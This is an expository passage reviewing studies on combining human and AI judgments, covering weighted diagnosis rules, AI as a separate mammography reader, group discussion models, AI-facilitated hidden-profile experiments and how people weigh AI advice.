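The largest test of a weighted rule is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), which used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

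A program first matched the free-text answers to a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for one disease counted as the same vote. Each diagnosis then received points from every list that contained it, equal to the weight of the doctor or model divided by the diagnosis's position on the list. If a doctor with a weight of 1 ranks pneumonia second and a model with a weight of 1.2 ranks it first, pneumonia gets 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 points. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one because many of them had answered only a few cases. Zöller and colleagues set the weights on one fifth of the cases, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with different splits.

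Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models combined did better than 85 percent of the physicians. Adding a single physician to any one model, or to all five, still made the result more accurate. Adding the best or second-best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

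A weaker judge can improve a stronger one because they make different mistakes. The right diagnosis was missing from a model's list in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38 percent of those cases, and a group of five physicians in 55 to 65 percent. When physicians and models were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong diagnosis.

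That last finding matters more here than it would for a yes-or-no question, where two members who are both wrong must agree. Suppose three judges are each right 40 percent of the time and their wrong answers never coincide. Any answer that gets two votes is then right, which happens in 35.2 percent of cases. In another 43.2 percent, one judge is right and all three answers differ, so a random pick among them is right a third of the time. Together, the judges are right in 49.6 percent of cases. On a question with only two answers, their majority vote would be right in only 35.2 percent, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

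Some of the results make the method or the models look better than they are. The models always gave five diagnoses and the physicians often gave fewer, so the models had more chances to include the right one, although this doesn't affect the comparisons of first choices. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues consider the improvements an upper bound on what clinics could expect. The models are also several generations old. Adding physicians helped the best of the five models least, and it is unknown whether a physician's list would still improve a late-2026 model's answers. No patient's treatment depended on the diagnoses. The best evidence on separate judgments in real care comes from breast screening.

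### How breast screening combines two readings

Screening programmes in much of Europe have two people read every mammogram separately, and each decides whether the woman should come back for more tests. If both think the images are normal, she gets a letter saying so. In the Swedish procedure, if either reader sees something suspicious, two radiologists look at the images together and decide in a consensus discussion. British centres call the equivalent step arbitration. Some use it only when the two readers disagree, and others whenever at least one reader wants to recall the woman.

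The procedure uses both aggregation and discussion, two of the arrangements in this debate. The first stage combines the readings by a rule that deliberately errs toward a second look, because an unnecessary one is much less harmful than a missed cancer. In the second stage, people who can see what the readers marked discuss the case, so their judgment is not independent of the readings.

When an AI replaces one of the two readers at a centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the procedure is nearly a hybrid confirmation tree, except that the tiebreakers work as a pair and can see the AI's marks.

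Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested an AI as a separate reader at a Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and a commercial system called Insight MMG read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and neither radiologist could see the other readings. A suspicious reading by any of the three sent the case to the consensus discussion. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found:

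| Readers in the first stage | Cancers found |
| --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI only | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists. The researchers had chosen the AI's threshold aiming to find about 2 percent more. "The AI only" means that radiologists would have held a consensus discussion only about the cases the AI had picked out. The radiologists in that discussion still made every recall decision.

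### What happened to cases that only the AI had flagged

A later analysis of the same trial looked at how the consensus discussion treated different readers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the results:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of these women recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
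| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| The AI | 4.6% | 22% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| The AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The radiologists recalled a woman about three times as often when one colleague had flagged her mammogram as when only the AI had. Yet the women recalled because of the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of flagged women found to have cancer, which is about 1.0 percent when only the AI flagged them, 0.5 percent when a single radiologist did, and 1.4 percent when two radiologists did but the AI did not. A majority vote among the three readers would have recalled all the women in that last group and none of those flagged only by the AI, although the two groups' cancer rates weren't very different.

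The researchers suspect that radiologists rely less on the AI than on each other. They acknowledge that another explanation could be that the AI picks up signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. The table doesn't show how many of the women who were not recalled had cancer, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

In Aberdeen, the human reviewers reacted to the AI in almost the same way. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study, in which 10,889 women had the usual two human readings in 2023 while an AI called Mia ran in the background. Staff saw the AI's opinion only in the 1,345 cases where it had flagged a woman whom the normal process would not have recalled. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women (4.1 percent), and 11 of those had cancer (20 percent).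 The normal process had found 106 cancers, so the AI's flags led to a tenth more. An earlier study of an AI used as an extra reader, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023), also reported 24 extra cancers from 70 extra recalls.

The Aberdeen reviewers took less than half a minute over most of these cases, but they usually had a reason for dismissing a case. In more than half of the cases they dismissed, they had compared the images with the woman's previous mammogram and seen no notable change. In another 30 percent, the spot that the AI had marked looked benign.

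Checking whether such dismissals are right requires following the women for years. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could do this because they used old mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London centres and had records of every cancer that appeared in the next three years or so. They replaced the original second reader with an AI from Google, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated the cases according to each centre's own practice.

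After arbitration, the AI arrangement was about as accurate as the original one. It caught 49.2 percent of cancers, compared with 48.0 percent for two human readers, and gave slightly fewer false alarms. Both percentages are low because they include cancers that appeared only after the screening, many of which may not have been visible at the time. Before arbitration, the AI arrangement had looked much better at detecting cancers early. At least one of its two readers had flagged 34 percent of the cancers that the programme found only at the women's next screening, three years later, compared with 12.8 percent for two humans. Arbitration cut these figures to 8.1 percent for the AI arrangement and 5.5 percent for two humans.

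So the arbiters lost most of the AI's initial advantage. They overruled it in 2,400 cases, including 93 in which the woman had cancer or later developed it. That is a cancer rate of about 4 percent, compared with 20 percent among the women whom this arrangement recalled, so the dismissals were reasonable as a policy. Some of the AI's correct flags were also based on the wrong part of the image. Expert readers had recorded the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who saw healthy tissue there and dismissed the flag was judging the AI's evidence correctly, even though the AI's answer was right.

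In my reading of these studies, the separate AI reading is useful and the evidence that radiologists unfairly ignore it is mixed.

 The Stockholm figures suggest such a bias, while the London follow-up suggests that most dismissals were sound.

### The Swedish trial in which the AI supported the radiologists

The better-known Swedish MASAI trial instead compared AI-supported mammography screening with ordinary double reading, randomly assigning 105,934 women to one or the other. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

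The AI in this trial sorted the mammograms into those that one radiologist would read and those that two would read, and it helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. It had no separate vote, and the radiologists' readings were not independent of it. The result is therefore good evidence for AI support but not for aggregation. If anything, it counts against the view that members must judge separately, since a team performed very well without doing so. It doesn't show that separate judgments would have done worse, because no group in the trial had the AI as a separate reader.

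A weak AI's influence can also do harm. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports an experiment in which the second reader's decision was final. The final decisions were 85.0 percent accurate when a radiologist had read first, but 80.8 percent accurate when the first reader was an AI with an accuracy of only 74.0 percent. This suggests that the second readers adopted some of the AI's mistakes.

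Britain's EDITH trial will soon test the separate reader on a much larger scale, with 700,000 women at 30 sites. The trial will examine whether software can replace the second human reader, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

### Cost

The tree takes more human labor than having one person take advice, because a second human must step in whenever the first human and the AI disagree. In *Beyond AI advice*, which found the tree more accurate than ordinary AI advice on ten datasets, such disagreements ranged from 22 percent of cases for book reviews to 49 percent for spotting fake hotel reviews. A hospital can limit staffing costs by having junior doctors judge first and calling in a senior doctor only for disagreements, which also gives the hardest cases to the best judge.

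The tree needs fewer humans than a majority vote among three humans. If each human is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the tree needs 1.38 humans per case on average and the vote needs 2.42, even if the third human votes only when the first two disagree. In Berger and colleagues' six datasets, the tree needed 28 to 44 percent fewer humans.

In breast screening, extra arbitration uses up some of the time that AI saves. At one of the London centres, the AI arrangement halved the number of human readings of the mammograms that the AI could process, but raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. The extra arbitrations would cancel the saving only if each took about 18 times as long as an ordinary reading, and Warren and colleagues assume that each takes five times as long. The Royal College of Radiologists still warns, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, that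 the EDITH trial will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Linked errors

All the formulas above assume independent errors, but real errors rarely are. Two doctors who trained at the same hospital may misread the same unusual lesion, and a blurred photograph can mislead everyone. Keeping the members apart stops them from influencing each other, but it doesn't remove shared causes of error.

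Berger and colleagues model the link between judges as a probability that one copies another. Suppose the second human copies the first human half the time and otherwise judges independently. When the second human copies, the tree gives the first human's answer, which is right 70 percent of the time. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the tree's overall accuracy falls from 82.6 to 76.3 percent, which is below the AI alone. The accuracy of a majority of three humans also falls, from 78.4 to 72.1 percent, if the second and third each copy the first human half the time.

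This explains much of what happened in the six datasets. In five of them, the humans' answers were more closely linked to each other than to the AI's. An AI was therefore a more useful third voter than another human, but the two humans shared too many mistakes to correct the AI well. Adding more AI systems may not help much, since the language models in Zöller and colleagues' study agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when the models were wrong.

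### Questions with no right answer

Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to questions of taste or value, because answers to them can't be accurate or inaccurate. A vote can still be a fair way to settle such a question, since it treats every voter alike. But that fairness is a reason to count the people whose interests are at stake, and there seems to be no reason to count a skin classifier among them.

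With three or more options, a majority can also contradict itself, as Condorcet himself discovered. Suppose three doctors rank the options for a patient as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor A | Wait | Biopsy | Operate |
| Doctor B | Biopsy | Operate | Wait |
| Doctor C | Operate | Wait | Biopsy |

Two of the three members prefer waiting to a biopsy, two prefer a biopsy to an operation, and two prefer an operation to waiting. Whichever option the team picks, a majority would prefer a different one. If the team votes on two options at a time, the order of the votes determines the winner.

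Many decisions mix a factual question with one about values, and a team can separate them. For example, if a violinist has a lesion on her fingertip, the team members can combine their estimates of the chance that it is malignant, and she can say how high that chance must be before she would accept an operation.

A rule works less well when only one member knows something relevant. A doctor who has heard that the patient injured the spot last week gets one vote, and so does a colleague who has seen only the photograph. A weighted rule might give her more influence if she says she is sure. But her colleague would still vote without knowing about the injury, and he might have changed his answer if she had told him.

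## The view that members should discuss until they agree

A vote only counts opinions, whereas a discussion lets members exchange the facts and reasons behind them, such as the patient's injury.

Discussion can take a team to a conclusion that no vote or average would reach. Suppose two doctors each put the chance that a lesion is malignant at 50 percent. One then hears about an injury, and the other finds an old photograph in which the spot looks the same. Each fact is three times as likely if the lesion is benign, and the two facts are otherwise unrelated. Each doctor alone would now put the chance of malignancy at 25 percent, so their average is 25 percent. But a doctor who knew both facts would put the odds at 1 to 9 (1/3 × 1/3), which is a chance of 10 percent.

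Discussion can also clear up misunderstandings. If one doctor votes "malignant" because she thinks the team is deciding on a biopsy, and the other votes "benign" because he thinks it is deciding on an operation, they may agree about the lesion. People may also be more willing to carry out a decision if they had a chance to argue about it first.

Once members have discussed a decision, their opinions are not independent. Their errors are linked, so Condorcet's theorem no longer applies. Whether discussion is worth this loss of independence depends on how it changes opinions, which researchers have modelled in two main ways.

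### Social decision schemes

The psychologist James Davis proposed the first model, the social decision scheme, in 1973. A scheme lists every way members' opinions can be split before the discussion and gives the probability that each split leads to each group choice. The table below applies three schemes to a question with two answers and a group of three members, who are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent errors. The last three columns show how often the group chooses the right answer under each scheme.

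| Members who are right at the start | How often this happens | Majority wins | Truth wins | Any member is equally likely to prevail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 34.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Accuracy of the group** | | **78.4%** | **97.3%** | **70.0%** |

"Truth wins" suits puzzles whose solution convinces everybody as soon as one member explains it. A diagnosis is rarely that clear. Suppose instead that a lone member who is right persuades the other two in a share *x* of cases, and that a lone member who is wrong does so in a share *y*. Then

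accuracy of the group = 0.784 + 0.189x − 0.441y

A lone dissenter is wrong 2.33 times as often as right (0.441/0.189). Discussion therefore beats a majority vote only if dissenters who are right persuade the others more than 2.33 times as often as dissenters who are wrong. If persuasion depends on confidence, not on being right, and both kinds of dissenter persuade the others 30 percent of the time, accuracy falls to 70.8 percent.

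Davis's model treats the members as interchangeable. A human-AI team would need separate rows for "only the AI is right" and "only one doctor is right", since the other members may yield more often in one case than in the other. The model also leaves out what the members say. Poole and Seibold point out in *A Comparison of Normative And Interactional Explanations of Group Decision-Making* that theories of this kind challenge the assumption that the interaction itself does much to determine the decision.

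### DeGroot's repeated averaging

The second model is for opinions on a scale, such as probabilities. In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group in which each member repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, using the same weights each time.

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of malignancy at 0.3 and an AI system puts it at 0.7. In each round the doctor gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.2, and the AI never changes its estimate. After one round the doctor's estimate is 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.38. The gap shrinks by a fifth each round, so her estimate is about 0.66 after ten rounds and keeps approaching 0.7. If the discussion goes on long enough, the result is therefore the same as complete deference, even though a weight of 0.2 resembles the usual discounting of advice.

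Now suppose that the AI also gives the doctor's figure a weight of 0.4. After one round they are at 0.38 and 0.54, after two at 0.412 and 0.476, and they eventually meet at about 0.433. With two members, the meeting point is

consensus = (b × human's opinion + a × AI's opinion) / (a + b)

where *a* is the weight that the human gives the AI and *b* is the weight that the AI gives the human. Here the doctor's opinion counts for two thirds and the AI's for one third. By the formula for the best weight on advice, that would be the most accurate compromise if the AI's error variance were twice the doctor's. Nothing in the process makes this likely, because the result depends on who yields more, and the member who yields less need not be the more accurate one.

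A careful doctor would not move again when the AI outputs 0.7 a second time, because she has learned nothing new. People in the model mistake repetition for new evidence, which suggests that such people will end up agreeing with any system that keeps giving the same answer. The model also leaves out new facts. The group's consensus can never fall outside the range of its initial opinions, so the two doctors at 25 percent could never get to 10.

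### Hidden profiles

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985, to test whether groups exchange facts. The researchers give some facts to every member and others to only one, so that the best option is clear from all the facts together but not from what any one member knows.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three a task like this, choosing the best of three candidates for a university post. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings on ten attributes. Everyone saw the ratings for four attributes, such as publications, and each member also saw ratings for two more that the others did not see, such as teaching and mentorship.

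| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A group that shares everything | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A vote before the discussion would be a three-way tie. A group that pools all its ratings can simply count them and pick A.

Groups often fail at such tasks because they keep talking about what everyone already knows. This happens partly because more people can mention a fact that everyone knows. If each of three members has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one of them comes up 40 percent of the time, while a fact known to all three comes up 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³).

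People's habits add to this. Members tend to bring up facts that favour the option they already prefer, according to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026). When someone mentions a fact that nobody else has seen, the others can't confirm it and may trust it less. Groups also tend to compare favourites early and then negotiate, which *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) calls a negotiation focus. In that paper's experiment, teams without an AI mentioned 58 percent of the facts that all members knew and 39 percent of those that only one member knew.

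Replacing the people with AI systems doesn't solve the problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gave hidden profiles to groups made up only of language models and found that they systematically failed to reason well together. A more promising idea is to have an AI help people share what they know. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) suggested that an AI could work out who has which information and encourage them to share it.

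### An AI facilitator that did not know the answer

Córdova and colleagues tested something close to this. They randomly assigned 138 groups of strangers, who talked by text chat, to three conditions of 46 groups each. In the first, groups had no help. In the second, each member had an assistant whose messages only that member saw. In the third, a single assistant wrote to the whole group.

The assistants ran on GPT-5. Whenever someone posted a message, the model rated from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by arguing for a candidate the group was neglecting. If the highest rating was above 70, the model wrote that type of message. If someone posted again in the meantime, the system dropped the message and started over to avoid interrupting.

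| | No help | Private assistants | Group assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups that voted unanimously for the best candidate | 15 (32.6%) | 26 (56.5%) | 26 (56.5%) |
| Privately held facts about that candidate that came up, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Groups in which at least two members had seen enough to prefer that candidate | 18 | 13 | 23 |

Both kinds of help raised the success rate by 24 points, though with so few groups the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. The group assistant seems to have worked roughly as intended, since members revealed more of what only they knew. The benefit of the private assistants is harder to explain, because those groups did not reveal significantly more private facts, although they repeated commonly known ones about half as often as unaided groups. Fewer of them than of the unaided groups had two members with good grounds for choosing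 A, yet far more of them chose A.

Córdova and colleagues suggest that the private messages may have helped members accept facts that contradicted their first choice. Another explanation is that the assistants made groups more likely to agree on something. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, so a group with one holdout counted as wrong. With either kind of help, members posted nearly 60 percent more messages expressing agreement, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. In 11 of the groups with help, no member had seen enough to prefer A, but six of these groups still chose A unanimously, compared with one of the eight unaided groups in that position. There were very few such groups, but adding up the facts that members had named would not have led them to A.

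Although the assistants did not know the answer and started without any ratings, their instructions listed the attributes. The group assistant's instructions also specified which member held which private attributes, which a facilitator in a real meeting would rarely know. The assistants' summaries listed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far, and this count defined the best candidate. A hospital team that disagrees about a treatment cannot settle the matter by counting.

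Participants rated the group assistant higher than the private ones, and some with private assistants disliked that each member got different messages. The study did not compare either kind of assistant with a trained human facilitator. The researchers excluded 48 groups, mostly because someone never cast a final vote, and half of the remaining groups finished in under eight minutes.

### More facts without better decisions

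Alsobay and colleagues had run a larger experiment with a less encouraging result. Their 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw an opening message encouraging them to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, either a sixth person or GPT-4o. Neither facilitator knew any facts about the cities.

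GPT-4o got people to talk. It addressed a member by name in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for the human facilitators. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of its groups, compared with 39 percent of unaided groups. Its groups also mentioned about 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups. Yet only 23 percent of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

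The missing facts were only part of the problem. If the groups had counted the advantages and disadvantages they had mentioned, 63 percent of those with GPT-4o and 60 percent of those without help would have picked the best city. Instead, most chose Myloria, the city that had looked best to every member at the start. Their choices were also much more closely related to the facts about Myloria than to the facts about the best city.

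About 90 percent of these groups were unanimous, although only about a quarter of all the groups chose the best city. Members also reported that they had done well and that the discussion had been productive. If discussion makes people more committed to a decision, it can evidently do so even when the decision is wrong.

Facilitation may have helped in one experiment and not in the other for several reasons. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, which posted when it judged that a message would help. In the other experiment, GPT-4o posted a 79-word message every 90 seconds, which some participants found distracting. Only the newer model played devil's advocate. Córdova and colleagues also told participants exactly how to identify the best candidate, whereas groups in the other experiment were choosing a city and could reasonably care more about the weather than about transport.

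The most important difference is probably which choices the members' initial facts supported. In the hiring task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the members had reason to disagree and one of them already had reason to support the right choice. In the city task, everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong city. Real teams whose members have similar training and read the same file may be closer to the city task, and there is no good evidence yet that an AI facilitator improves decisions in that situation.

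### AI members with all or some of the facts

In an experiment at the University of Mannheim, Zercher and colleagues gave the AI facts of its own. Teams of students met in person to choose the best of four pilots. The AI was a chatbot called Alex that ran on GPT-3.5, which is very weak by the standards of late 2026.

| Team | Teams that chose the best pilot |
| --- | --- |
| Three people | 7 of 25 (28.0%) |
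| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Two people and an AI with the third member's facts | 8 of 28 (28.6%) |

Guessing among the four pilots would succeed 25 percent of the time. The fully informed AI made a large difference, but this gives little support to discussion, because the AI already had everything the members could have told each other and the researchers had set it up to recommend the best pilot. A team that adopted its recommendation would have been right, so about a third of the teams did worse by deciding for themselves.

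The partly informed AI is the fairer test, since it had to contribute facts as a human member would. It recommended the wrong pilot because its own facts favoured that pilot, but the team needed those facts to find the right one. These teams discussed the AI's facts at length and mentioned 58 percent of the facts that only one member held, compared with 39 percent in the all-human teams, but they were no more accurate. They often questioned what the AI told them, trusted it less than the other teams trusted the fully informed version, and tended to return to their earlier opinions.

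As in the city task, getting more facts into the conversation was not enough for teams to choose correctly. Eight teams with the partly informed AI chose the best pilot, and in all eight at least one person had preferred that pilot before the discussion. The same was true of six of the seven all-human teams that succeeded. In the terms of Davis's model, the right answer was almost never chosen without a human supporter at the start. The comparison is imperfect because the teams with the partly informed AI had only two people.

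Zercher and colleagues say the distrust arose because nobody could confirm what only the AI knew. This weakens the case for AI as a team member, because an AI is most useful when it knows something the others don't. People might trust a system more if it showed them the source document for each fact, but the experiment did not test this.

### AI members with a vote

Alex could join the discussion but had no formal vote. In 2023, the essay-grading committees in *Competent but Rigid* gave AESER the same vote as each of the two teachers. A scoring program supplied AESER's opinions, and a researcher behind the scenes chose when AESER spoke and which template it used. The three members first ranked the essays separately, then explained their rankings, discussed them for up to 15 minutes and voted.

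Of the 11 teachers whose initial ranking differed from AESER's, seven switched to it. Many of them credited the other teacher's arguments rather than AESER's. The discussions changed more individual rankings than committee decisions, because AESER's ranking already had a majority in eight of the ten committees. In those eight, at least one teacher had ranked the essays exactly as AESER did before the discussion.

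AESER was much like the member in DeGroot's model who never changes their opinion. It offered to change its ranking only when its own scores were too close to decide between, and did so only if both teachers agreed. Teachers complained that it ignored their arguments and lost track of the discussion. A late-2026 chatbot would have less trouble following the conversation, but it might give in too easily.

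The teachers did value some of what AESER contributed. Twelve of the 20 said its questions made them think again. A few said senior teachers have more power over the outcome of such meetings. One thought AESER could help challenge authorities, and another said it didn't seem afraid to express its opinions. Still, 11 of the 20 preferred it to work as an assistant.

When a human and two AI systems decide by majority vote, the human's vote matters only if the AI systems disagree, so a person who spots an error that both have made cannot stop it by voting. In *How Being Outvoted by AI Teammates Impacts Human-AI Collaboration*, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people design bridges with two AI systems, with one vote each on what to do next. According to a summary republished by OAIMA, 175 engineering students took part in 30 trials each. Those who lost a vote did not react very negatively if the team's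 choice turned out better than their own. But even one AI that was often wrong made the team perform significantly worse.

An AI facilitator is safer in this respect, because it cannot outvote anyone and doesn't need to be right about the question itself. But it still influences which facts the group hears again and who speaks next, and when it plays devil's advocate it argues for a particular option. If groups rely on AI more than individuals do, a slanted summary could do as much damage as a bad vote and would be harder to spot afterwards.

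### AI-drafted statements on questions of value

Many group decisions, unlike hidden profiles, have no right answer. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a social or political question. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept, the members rank and criticise them, and the model revises the draft. Participants generally preferred its statements to those by human mediators, and their views tended to move closer together.

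Here the members don't have to talk to each other, and the AI supplies the wording they agree on. Córdova and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, in which the AI supports the discussion and people make the judgment.

Agreement on a statement can hide a disagreement about what to do. Suppose a panel of patients has to advise a screening programme on how high a woman's risk of cancer must be before she is recalled for tests. One member thinks 1 percent and another thinks 5 percent. Both might sign a statement that the programme should recall women "when the risk is significant", but the programme would still have no threshold. If both would reluctantly accept anything between 2 and 4 percent, whoever drafts the statement effectively decides how many women have further tests, and this is easy to overlook because everyone has signed.

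People may also sign a statement without believing it, as players in the shape-description game settled on descriptions they did not much agree with. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies language models that support a dissenting minority, by presenting counterarguments or by mediating, in groups where some members have more power than others. In a hospital, the dissenter may well be a junior doctor who would otherwise sign because her senior colleague already has.

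## Whether the person deciding can tell good AI advice from bad

The case for giving one person the final decision depends heavily on how well that person can tell good AI advice from bad. Suppose doctors are right 70 percent of the time, an AI is right 80 percent of the time and all their errors are independent. A doctor and the AI are then both wrong in only 6 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.2), so a doctor who always sided with whichever of them was right would be 94 percent accurate. If she couldn't tell good advice from bad at all, she would do best to follow the AI every time and be 80 percent accurate. The hybrid confirmation tree, which sends disagreements to a second doctor, would be 82.6 percent accurate without anyone having to judge the AI's advice.

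*Beyond AI advice* divides the accuracy of an advised person into three parts:

- The person and the AI are both right, with probability *ha*.
- The person is right, the AI is wrong and the person rejects its advice, with probability *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*).
- The person is wrong, the AI is right and the person takes its advice, with probability (1 − *h*)*aH*.

As before, *h* is the person's accuracy when working alone and *a* is the AI's. When the AI's advice contradicts a person's answer, the hit rate *H* is how often the person takes the advice if it is right, and the false alarm rate *F* is how often they take it if it is wrong. The formula assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with.

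### Discrimination and response bias

The hit rate and false alarm rate come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is right advice. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and response bias is a general tendency to take advice or reject it. Someone who takes all contradictory advice has 100 percent for both rates, and someone who takes none has 0 percent for both, so neither shows any discrimination.

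The standard formulas are

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, and a rate of 84 percent becomes about 1. Discrimination of 0 means that the person is guessing. A positive response bias means that the person leans towards rejecting advice, and a negative one means that the person leans towards taking it.

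Researchers often use the term "appropriate reliance" for people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination", a definition quoted in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). The second half matters because a doctor may suspect that the AI is right and still stick to her own answer.

### The ten-dataset comparison

*Beyond AI advice* uses over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people from ten published datasets. Four datasets cover medical images, three cover online reviews, and the other three cover deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The AI systems were right 77 percent of the time overall, ranging from 52 percent for ChatGPT 3.5 on headlines (counting "unsure" as wrong) to 87 percent for a simple text classifier that looked for fake hotel reviews.

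The tree was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points on average. In four of the ten, the margin of error was wide enough to include no advantage. The average advantage is well established, though, and it comes from what happened when the AI contradicted the first person:

| When the AI contradicted the first person | Advised person | Second human in the tree |
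| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI was right: share who sided with it | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong: share who rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

When people disagreed with the AI's advice, they mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the AI was right. This protected them from wrong advice, but the AI was right more often than wrong in these disagreements (21 percent of all cases, compared with 13 percent).

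In the example of the 70 percent doctor and the 80 percent AI, these rates give 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082, or about 75.4 percent. That is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone, and about seven points worse than the tree. If she continued to reject 80 percent of the wrong advice, she would have to take 64 percent of the right advice, instead of 34 percent, to match the tree. If she still took only 34 percent of the right advice, she would reach only 78.2 percent even by rejecting all the wrong advice.

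### Poor discrimination or too much caution

*Beyond AI advice* attributes the gap to people discriminating poorly between good and bad advice and to their taking too little of it. The average rates suggest that the second reason explains most of the gap. By the formulas above, discrimination was 0.43 for the advised people and 0.48 for the second humans in the tree, who never saw any advice but whose agreement with the AI can be scored in the same way. Response bias differed much more, at 0.63 for the advised people and −0.31 for the second humans. These figures are rough because they come from averages that hide differences between datasets.

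The remedy differs greatly between two of the datasets. In the hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so people could have matched the tree by taking more advice. In the book reviews, people were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent, and people already took about as much advice as they rejected, so only getting much better at telling good advice from bad would have helped them.

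The gain from taking more advice is also limited. With discrimination of 0.43, the doctor in the example does best by taking nearly all the advice, right or wrong, which makes her about 80.4 percent accurate. She would then add almost nothing to the AI's accuracy. Accuracy alone would justify giving her the final decision only if she got better at telling when the AI is wrong.

The tree has a similar problem. In the ten datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The tree settled about 21 of these correctly, while people who received advice settled about 17 or 18 correctly. But someone who always followed the AI would also have settled about 21 correctly. On average, then, the tree did better than advised people but no better than the AI.

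### Weaknesses of the comparison

Here too, the researchers calculated the tree's results from old answers that people had given without advice, and nobody actually worked in a tree.

The 34 and 80 percent figures are also partly estimates. In six datasets, the same people answered before and after seeing the advice. In the other four, the researchers compared people who had advice with people who didn't, and inferred how many had changed their minds. They counted implausible results, such as a rate above 100 percent, as zero, which may understate how often people changed their minds.

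The tree also used more human labour, because some cases needed a second person. The share of cases that did was lowest for experts watching colonoscopy videos, at 20 percent, although the paper's main text gives the lowest share as 22 percent. The tree's performance depended a lot on how accurate the second person was. If that person came from the least accurate third of participants, the tree did about one to three points worse than AI advice. An organisation with a second person available could also have them check the advised person's decisions, which might narrow the gap, but the paper did not test this.

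### What explanations do

An AI that gives its reasons might help people spot its mistakes. A doctor who sees that the classifier has focused on a ruler at the edge of the photograph can discount its answer.

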